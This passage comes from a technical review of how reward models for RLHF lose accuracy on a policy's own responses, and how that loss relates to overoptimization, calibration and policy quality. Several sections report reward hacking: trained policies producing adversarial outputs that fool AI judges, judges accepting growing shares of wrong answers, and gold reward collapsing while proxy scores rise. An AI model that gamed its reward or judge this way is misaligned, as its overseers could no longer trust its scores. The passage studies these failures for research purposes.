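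*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) gives more informative results for a simplified problem. The input is a long list of normally distributed numbers, which stands in for a prompt and its response. The true reward depends only on one hidden combination of those numbers, and the curve relating the reward to that combination has a maximum. This is called a *single-index model*. A two-layer network first has to discover the combination, just as real reward models have to learn which features matter, and then fits the curve.

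Higuchi and colleagues compare two policies: one tilted by the true reward and one tilted by the learned reward $\hat r$. They show that the loss in true reward is at most

$$\frac{2M}{\beta}\; D\; \min_{c}\,\big\|\hat r - r^* - c\big\|,$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward in the region considered. The last factor is the root mean squared error on the (weighted) training distribution, after subtracting the best constant $c$. $D$ plays the part of the coverage coefficient: it measures how well the training distribution covers the two policies and the path between them.

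The factor $1/\beta$ is new. Tang and colleagues take the policy as given and bound how misleading its score can be. Here the reward model's error also shapes the policy, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the policy more sensitive to that error. A small average error on the reference distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy.

The analysis also covers reward models fitted with exponential weights, which emphasize the high-reward region where the tilted policy ends up. Those weights can come from the observed rewards or from an earlier, imperfect reward model. With weights from an imperfect model, the bound includes an additional density factor, which limits how strongly the weights can concentrate on a few inputs. This factor grows at most like $(1/\beta)^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of independent directions that the true reward and the network's neurons use. This polynomial growth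 is much slower than $e^{2R/\beta}$, but it is still steep when $d$ is large.

For $d = 10$, ignoring changes in $D$, halving $\beta$ raises the part of the bound that comes from limited data about 11-fold. That part shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so offsetting this increase would take about 16,000 times as much data. With weights from the observed rewards and an ordinary rounded maximum, about 45 times as much would be enough. These figures describe an upper bound, so the actual error may grow more slowly.

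Higuchi and colleagues conclude that a smaller $\beta$, which means harder optimization, brings the policy closer to the best responses if the reward model is right, but makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful. For any tolerated level of learning error, the admissible values of $\beta$ depend on the size of the network and the amount of data. They also find that $\beta$ must stay above some minimum while the network is still discovering the hidden combination, because overly extreme weighting at that stage concentrates training on a few misleading high-reward samples. Once the network has found the combination, $\beta$ can be lowered.

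How far this applies to language models is uncertain. The inputs are normally distributed variables instead of text, the labels are noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and the analysis assumes that policy training reaches the exact optimum. The result also depends on the reward being smooth. In the single-index model, inputs close to the best one have nearly the same reward, so the policy spreads its probability over them. Rewards for text need not be smooth, and a single peculiar phrase may score far higher than anything similar to it.

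## How much accuracy is lost on a policy's own responses?

A reward model can correctly rank 76% of pairs written in the style of its dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Part of this drop reflects harder pairs rather than a worse reward model, because two responses from the same policy tend to be close in quality. Reinforcement learning can lower accuracy further, in one experiment almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

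### Measuring on-policy accuracy

To measure on-policy accuracy, a researcher saves a copy of the policy during training (a *checkpoint*) and samples two responses from it for each of many prompts. Labelers or a gold reward determine which response in each pair is better, and accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the reward model scores that response higher.

With $n$ independent pairs and an accuracy of $a$, the 95% margin of error is $m = 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The number of labels for a given margin is therefore

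$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}.$$

When accuracy is around 65%, estimating it to within 3 points takes about 970 pairs, and estimating it to within 1 point takes nine times as many. Estimating the change between two checkpoints to within 3 points takes about 1,940 pairs from each, because both estimates are uncertain. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs takes fewer, because only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other incorrectly affect the difference. If these make up 20% of the total, about 850 pairs are enough. The pairs should come from different prompts, since a reward model that misjudges one response to a prompt may misjudge similar ones.

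Noisy labels make a loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. Labelers who each pick the better response 84% of the time agree with one another 73% of the time, which was the agreement rate in the InstructGPT project. Measured against such labelers, a reward model with a true accuracy of 65% appears 60% accurate, and every difference in accuracy shrinks to 68% of its real size. Detecting a difference then takes about twice as many labels as it would without noise.

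AI judges don't remove this problem. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that one AI judge agreed with the gold reward on 87% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if its abstentions count as half agreement. The first checkpoint should also come early. In a pilot run from the same project, the KL divergence passed 4 nats before the first planned validation, so the researchers reran it with a validation every ten steps.

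### Accuracy before policy training begins

Razin and colleagues measured offline and on-policy accuracy for the same reward models. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model they fine-tuned on instructions and answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several other language models respond to each prompt. The researchers relabeled these pairs with ArmoRM, their gold reward.

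They trained five reward models, each starting from the fine-tuned policy, and varied only the training pairs. Each prompt came with either its UltraFeedback pair or a pair sampled from the policy. They measured accuracy on prompts set aside for policy training.

| Training prompts with the policy's own pairs | Offline accuracy (UltraFeedback pairs) | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.762 | 0.587 |
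| 25% | 0.754 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.758 | 0.640 |
| 75% | 0.732 | 0.656 |
| 100% | 0.630 | 0.660 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's pairs than on UltraFeedback pairs. Replacing half of its training pairs raised on-policy accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered offline accuracy by only 0.4. Replacing the last quarter raised on-policy accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered offline accuracy by 10.2. A developer who looked only at offline accuracy would see almost no difference between the first three models, although their on-policy accuracy ranges from 59% to 64%.

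All these figures describe the policy before any reinforcement learning. The loss comes from the difference between the models that wrote UltraFeedback and the reference policy, so a KL penalty can't prevent it. (Accuracy isn't the only property that affects training; the spread of the scores, or reward variance, matters too.)

### Separating shift from difficulty

UltraFeedback may pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. Two samples from one policy are usually more alike, so a small scoring error can reverse their ranking.

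A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let the true difference in reward between the two responses be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $d$, and let the error in the scored difference be independent and normal with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{d}{s}.$$

If $d/s = 1.08$, accuracy is 76.2%. If the true differences shrink to 26% of their former size and the errors stay the same, accuracy falls to 58.7%. Harder comparisons alone could therefore produce the entire drop that Razin and colleagues measured.

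Comparing different reward models on the same pairs shows that harder pairs can't explain the whole drop. On the policy's own pairs, the model trained entirely on such pairs reached 66.0% accuracy, while the one trained on UltraFeedback reached 58.7%. Both were tested on identical pairs, so the 7.3-point difference comes from the training data. The other 10.2 points of the drop are the difference between a model trained and tested on UltraFeedback (76.2%) and one trained and tested on the policy's pairs (66.0%). This is only a rough estimate of how much harder the policy's pairs are, because pairs of similar responses may also teach a reward model less.

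Differences in difficulty can also make a loss look smaller than it is. The model trained only on the policy's pairs scored 66.0% on-policy and 63.0% on the offline UltraFeedback pairs, a gap of 3 points. But the UltraFeedback pairs are easier, and a model trained on them ranks 76.2% correctly. Compared with that model, the accuracy lost on unfamiliar responses was 13.2 points.

Another way to control for difficulty is to match pairs by the gap in their gold rewards. This means sorting the offline and on-policy pairs into bands with similar gaps and comparing accuracy within each band. If accuracy is still lower on the policy's pairs, the size of the gap can't be the reason. The method depends on the gold reward's scale, which may be less reliable on unusual text. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes a related design that uses pairs matched on gold reward to build a taxonomy of model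 behaviors. If two responses have equal gold rewards, any consistent proxy preference between them is an error by the gold reward's standard.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) created the shift artificially in an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an open reward model and a dataset of summaries that people had compared, then randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompts, the responses or both. They raised the probability of a change to create a larger shift.

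Accuracy fell in every case, but changes to the responses reduced it more than changes to the prompts. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, possibly because the reward model judged the summaries largely by their fluency and style, without checking them closely against the source text.

The experiment provides little evidence about the size of the loss in RLHF, because a policy in training writes fluent text, not scrambled text. Scrambling also changes the quality of the summaries, but accuracy is still measured against the human choice between the originals. Once both summaries are random words, no reward model could recover that choice, so accuracy has to approach 50%. Pikus and colleagues don't claim that random word changes represent all distribution shifts.

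Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used real datasets instead. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, on HH-RLHF (conversations that people judged) or on votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and tested each model on the other datasets. The results for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, were:

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
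|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Each column holds the test pairs fixed. On HH-RLHF pairs, the model trained on UltraFeedback was 12.4 points less accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs was 19.7 points higher than on HH-RLHF pairs, so more than a third of that gap reflects how hard the HH-RLHF pairs are to rank. On Arena pairs, the model trained on UltraFeedback lost no accuracy. A change of dataset can therefore reduce accuracy a great deal or hardly at all, and the loss can differ when the training and test datasets are swapped.

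Larger models were usually more accurate, but their accuracy fell by about as much on other datasets. Across the three training sets, the average drop from the training dataset's own test pairs to the other datasets was 10.6 points for Gemma-2B, 10.2 for Gemma-7B and 10.3 for Mistral-7B. The datasets differ in their prompts and judges (people for some, GPT-4 for others) as well as their responses. These drops therefore reflect how well reward models transfer in general, which involves a broader shift than the one created when a policy drifts from its starting point.

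### Accuracy during policy training

Ackermann and colleagues tracked accuracy during training in a toy problem in which each "response" is a point in a plane. Their reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward everywhere. It was accurate on the initial policy's samples, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then fell.

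In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured the same quantity for language models that summarize Reddit posts. The fine-tuned starting policy generated the responses for the preference data, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled them. Because the data policy was also the reference policy, any later loss of accuracy came from changes in the policy during training.

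The policy was trained with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50%. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed.

Ono and colleagues also counted how often a response scored above its group's average on the proxy reward but below it on the gold reward, or the reverse. The advantage then has the wrong sign, so the update reinforces a below-average response or suppresses an above-average one. The share of wrong signs grew throughout training.

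Their method reduces, and sometimes reverses, the influence of responses whose sign would flip after a small change to the reward model's last layer. Accuracy stayed around 60% with this method. The final policy, based on 1-billion-parameter Pythia, beat human-written summaries 60% of the time according to the gold reward, compared with 21% for Dr.GRPO and 16% for the starting policy.

The two training methods produce different policies, and therefore different test pairs, so the gap between 50% and 60% again reflects both the reward model's errors and the difficulty of the pairs. Training can make a policy's responses much more alike. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, and in one run 94% of the outputs at the best checkpoint began with the same line. If a policy's responses become nearly interchangeable, accuracy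 approaches 50% even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. But in the Reddit experiment the gold reward collapsed, which shows that the errors were harmful.

That damage doesn't always occur. When Ono and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for both the policy and the reward model, ordinary Dr.GRPO raised the win rate on summaries from 36% to 90%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. On AlpacaFarm's more varied instructions, Dr.GRPO lowered the win rate from 48% to 42%. The researchers' own method helped more when the reward model was small, and they believe this is because small reward models become inaccurate faster.

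#### Generative reward models and AI judges

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes its verdict on two responses as text, sometimes after reasoning about them. Raychev and colleagues trained such models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of human-written Reddit stories labeled by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. For one 4-billion-parameter model that reasons first, training raised accuracy on these stories from 60.0% to 83.2%.

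The policy then learned from that kind of judge's verdicts on its own stories. Its Elo rating under the gold model peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 Elo points after their peak with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that only gave an answer. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the difference may not be due to reasoning.

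These declines don't measure the judges' accuracy on the policy's own responses. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct that accuracy from stored verdicts but couldn't reliably match the verdicts to individual responses, so they didn't rely on the resulting percentages. They also caution that their gold model's 79% agreement with Reddit votes applies to human-written stories and may not hold for the policy's stories.

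Math problems don't require a gold model, because a program can check the answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports training two small policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training ran for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty, against AI judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The judges accepted a growing share of the answers while the policies' accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell, so more of the accepted answers must have been wrong.

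Without such a check, a proxy and its gold judge may make the same mistake. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a gold-standard judge by learning to produce adversarial outputs. Those outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Such shared mistakes make the measured on-policy accuracy too high.

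### How gold reward changes with distance

Gao and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of these errors on the policy. They plotted the gain in gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point. The square root is a natural scale for small changes, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while the reward changes in direct proportion. Their data fit two curves, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

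$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ describe the early benefit of optimization, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ with a gain of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a'/b'-1}$ with a gain of $b'd$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the best-of-n curve peaks at a KL divergence of 25 with a gain of 2.5, and the gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of 100.

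Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. Policy size made little difference, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that they tested only two sizes. Later evidence is more mixed. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a fixed 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two larger policies' gold ratings peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. With judges that gave only an answer, without reasoning, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

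Aouad and colleagues extended the scaling law to include the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their version explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments and holds for both best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting. But the decline doesn't appear in every experiment. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found no rise and fall in gold reward using best-of-n sampling with up to 256 responses, so it looked for the pattern in reinforcement learning instead.

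#### Where the peak falls

The peak has an exact interpretation when the policy is the reference policy tilted by $\exp(\lambda\hat r)$, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Differentiating the average true reward on a prompt with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r,\, r^*).$$

More optimization increases the true reward as long as the reward model's score and the true reward have a positive covariance on the policy's current responses. The true reward peaks when this covariance reaches zero, and further optimization lowers it. The formula doesn't include the covariance on the original dataset.

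Accuracy can still be high at that point, because it counts every pair equally, while the covariance gives more weight to pairs with large differences in score and true reward. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, the true reward peaks at $\beta \approx 0.26$, where the reward model still ranks 78% of pairs of different types correctly. Its mistakes all involve C, and they are large enough to cancel the benefit of the many correct rankings of A and B. An on-policy accuracy well above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that more training will help.

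*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) derives a similar measure for checking a proxy without running reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the measure multiplies the advantage the proxy assigns to each response by the advantage a trusted expert model assigns to it, then averages the products. Using advantages instead of raw scores removes differences between prompts, which could otherwise make two reward models look more or less alike than they are.

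In the same work, better proxies generally agreed more with the expert. A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round of training. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust.

### Calibration

Accuracy shows how often a reward model is wrong, and *calibration* shows whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated reward model is right on 80% of the pairs to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

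$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$.

In the word-scrambling experiment, Pikus and colleagues found that calibration depended on how much the responses were changed. Small changes lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Large changes lowered its confidence as well, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. A well-calibrated model can still be useless for ranking. For example, a model that always predicts 50% and is right half the time has no calibration error. Changes to the prompts had little effect on calibration.

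Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked the calibration of AI judges while a policy trained. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on mathematics problems and produced 25,600 answers per run. A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. They compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One, their company's product, has an extra output layer trained to give probabilities for a list of options. The other uses the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. They calibrated both on 1,024 answers from four other language models and then left them unchanged.

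| Judge | ECE on the calibration answers | ECE on the policy's answers | Chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one (policy's answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained output layer | 0.048 | 0.074 | 95.6% |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.062 | 0.141 | 94.3% |

The two judges looked similar on the calibration answers, but on the policy's answers the second had nearly twice the calibration error of the first. Throughout training, the first judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the second's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. Underestimating every answer to a problem by the same amount would do no harm under GRPO.

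The high figures for ranking in the last column overstate how useful the judges are for training. They include comparisons between answers to different problems, where a judge can do better by scoring answers to easy problems higher, since those are more likely to be correct. GRPO only compares answers to the same problem with each other. When exactly one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the first judge ranked it highest 59% of the time and the second 52%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

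Calibration may not stay stable in longer runs. The policy changed only modestly over 100 steps of training with a KL penalty, with its accuracy on a standard test rising from 72% to 77%. The GSM8K judges that accepted more and more answers were used in longer training without that penalty.

Changing the problems hurt calibration more. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The company's judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.11. Across problems, it still scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time.

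Much of this is explained by the share of correct answers, which was 36% in the calibration data and 17% on the hard problems. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers were each distributed as before, then by Bayes' rule, answers scored 0.50 that had been correct half the time would be correct only 27% of the time on the hard problems. The reverse happened on the full set of problems, where the starting policy solved 69% of the problems at least half the time and the judges' scores were too low. Pikus and colleagues found instead that prompts hardly affect calibration, perhaps because scrambling a prompt doesn't change how often the policy answers it correctly.

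A small set of trusted labels can reveal such errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) first fits a curve that predicts trusted labels from the judge's scores, constrained so that a higher score never predicts lower quality. It then uses a few more labels to test whether the curve still holds for each new policy. The curve can also account for response length, so that the judge's preference for long answers isn't mistaken for quality when a new policy writes longer responses.

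## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Public benchmarks rank reward models by offline accuracy, and developers often choose one ranked near the top. This works well for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, accuracy distinguishes bad reward models from adequate ones, but the most accurate of the adequate ones often doesn't train the best policy. One reason is that the policy's own responses differ from those in the benchmark. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and it counts every mistake equally, although some hardly affect training.

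### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which keeps the benchmark separate from the tests developers later use on the finished policy.

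The first check compared benchmark scores with results from best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they selected. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

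They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu's preference data (alone or with other data) | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
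| Built on Tulu, trained only on other preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. The Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but barely improved the policy. Without the three deliberately weak models, the benchmark score has a rank correlation of about 0.67 with the best-of-16 result and −0.72 with the PPO result. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) Other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, show the same pattern.

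Two of the reward models were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than the one built on Tulu (72.9 versus 67.9) but produced a worse policy (54.5 versus 60.4). Weakening the KL penalty didn't eliminate the difference. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. Sharing a pretrained model isn't enough, because Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. The experiment involved only one policy and one mismatched starting model, so the size of the effect for other models is unknown.

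The cause is also unknown, but one clue is that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models score responses from eight language models. The bias could push the policy toward another model's style during PPO, but it would have little effect in best-of-16 sampling, where every candidate comes from Tulu.

For the two reward models trained only on preference data other than Tulu's, they blame unfamiliar prompts. Unfamiliar responses could equally be the cause, because Tulu's preference data include responses written by the policy's starting model.

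### Why best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can disagree

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues point out that no reward model can do better here than a perfectly accurate one, which always picks the best of the $n$ candidates. Reinforcement learning also uses how far apart the scores are, because a response's advantage determines how strongly an update reinforces it.

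The two methods also apply the reward model to different text. Best-of-n sampling uses it to score the starting policy's responses to the test questions. PPO uses it to score the changing policy's responses to training prompts, so the test results also depend on how well that training generalizes to the test questions.

The two methods sometimes agree. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both responses in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's personal criteria. With each of six reward models, they ran best-of-16 sampling and PPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and an AI judge scored the results against those criteria.

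All six reward models improved the policy's average score under best-of-16 sampling, from 0.136 to between 0.179 and 0.226. PPO, which ran without a KL penalty, produced scores from 0.077 to 0.333, and two policies ended below the untrained model. The reward models still ranked in almost the same order under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.94. None of the six came from the policy's model family, so lineage could not change their order as it did in the Tulu experiment.

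Accuracy was a much weaker predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. The least accurate reward model, at about 54%, gave the second-best results with both methods. Ma and colleagues' benchmark did better than two older personalized benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, and they call it a faithful predictor. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

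### Scores that are too close together

Razin and colleagues prove that an accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly. Their theorem concerns *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's own responses to a prompt.

The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every response. Let $V$ be the policy's average score on the prompt. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for the logit $\theta_y$ of response $y$ is

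$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - V\big).$$

Squaring these terms and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient. Since a probability is at most 1, $\pi(y)^2 \le \pi(y)$, and therefore

$$\|\nabla V\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(\hat r(y)-V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(\hat r(y)-V\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\hat r).$$

The gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the scores, so the objective is almost flat if all the likely responses have nearly the same score. The true reward doesn't appear in this bound, so a more accurate reward model can't make the gradient large if its scores are still nearly equal.

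The three types of response from earlier, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and true rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. A reward model could score them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, and use the rest of its range, from −1 to 1, only for responses that the policy almost never writes. It would rank every pair correctly, but B's score would be only 0.0062 above the policy's average, whereas its true reward is 0.124 above. B's logit would therefore rise 20 times more slowly than under the true reward. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training would leave the policy close to where it started, because dividing the differences in score by 20 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by 20.

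A real language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so the general proof takes more steps. It starts from an earlier result that low reward variance also makes the gradient small for models that choose each token with a softmax. A small gradient at the start doesn't guarantee slow progress, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. The time $t$ until the average true reward rises by a fixed amount is then at least

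$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(\hat r)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold.

Two further theorems apply to policies with separate logits, trained with exact gradients. The first shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above all the others. The second shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses but nearly equal scores to another's.

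Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the reward variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments. Reward variance is easy to check because it requires samples and scores but no labels.

### Variance and accuracy in an experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with the five reward models they had trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and the policy's own pairs. They added a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. They put all six on the same scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO. The table compares properties of the reward models, measured before policy training, with the rise in gold reward after one epoch.

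| Property | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Offline accuracy | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.940 | 0.828 |

The negative correlations for accuracy don't mean that accuracy does harm. The sixth reward model is perfectly accurate, but the researchers built it to have low variance (0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the trained models). It shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but because there are only six data points, it also lowers the correlations for accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are in the set.

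Without the sixth model, variance no longer predicts the gain in gold reward better than on-policy accuracy does. Only one ordering of the six models by gain is consistent with the published rank correlations. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models identically, so in that ordering both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain across those five. Offline accuracy predicted the gain poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.3. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the better reward models succeeded because they separated the policy's responses more widely or because they ranked them more accurately.

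The gold reward had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any trained model. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly.

### Mistakes that help and mistakes that hurt

Variance describes the scores as a whole, whereas *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual scoring errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy gradient training.

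The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response, which leads to overoptimization. Other errors are benign, meaning they have almost no effect on training. A wrong score is usually benign if it is still below the policy's average score, because training generally makes such a response less likely anyway, but the error does matter if the response is the best one. A wrong score can also be benign if the starting policy hardly ever writes the response. This is guaranteed only for limited training, because the response's starting probability has to be exponentially small in the training time. Type C started at 1% and still came to dominate the policy's responses when training reached its optimum.

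A beneficial error gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise get stuck on. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%.

The average true reward starts at 0. By the gradient formula, the best response's logit rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre response's at $0.50 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. The mediocre response gains eight times as fast because the policy writes it more often, and the best response's probability falls. Once the policy writes the mediocre response almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and there is little reward variance, so training stalls.

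Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The average score at the start is then −0.9. The best response's logit rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$ and every other logit falls, so the policy moves directly toward the best response.

The wrong reward is faster despite its lower initial variance (0.19 compared with 0.82). Initial variance can therefore be misleading too, because the later collapse in variance is what matters here.

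Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If $p$ is the best response's starting probability, training on the true reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the wrong reward takes at most order $p^{-1}$. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly, doubling only when the best response becomes about 8,000 times rarer. The result also assumes that learning one response has no direct effect on another's logit. Good and mediocre answers to a real prompt often share features, so learning one can raise the other's probability, and the delay may disappear.

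The same mechanism produces a second harmful error, in which the reward model gives a middling score to a bad response that the policy writes often. The score is too low for the policy to end up favoring this response, but it can stall training for a long time.

An experiment with a real language model suggests that such traps occur in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints, one much easier for the model than the other. When each satisfied constraint earned half a point, the policy learned only the easy one. When only satisfying both earned a reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With two constraints of similar difficulty, both schemes tended to work. The model also learned some pairs of unequal difficulty quickly with partial credit, so the trap isn't inevitable.

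### Counting only the harmful mistakes

This analysis suggests a different way to score a reward model. *Harm-aware accuracy* forgives a wrong ranking if the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, $\bar V(x)$, which the researchers estimated from ten samples. For pairs of responses, it is the share of pairs for which

$$\hat r(x,y_l) < \max\big\{\hat r(x,y_w),\; \bar V(x)\big\}.$$

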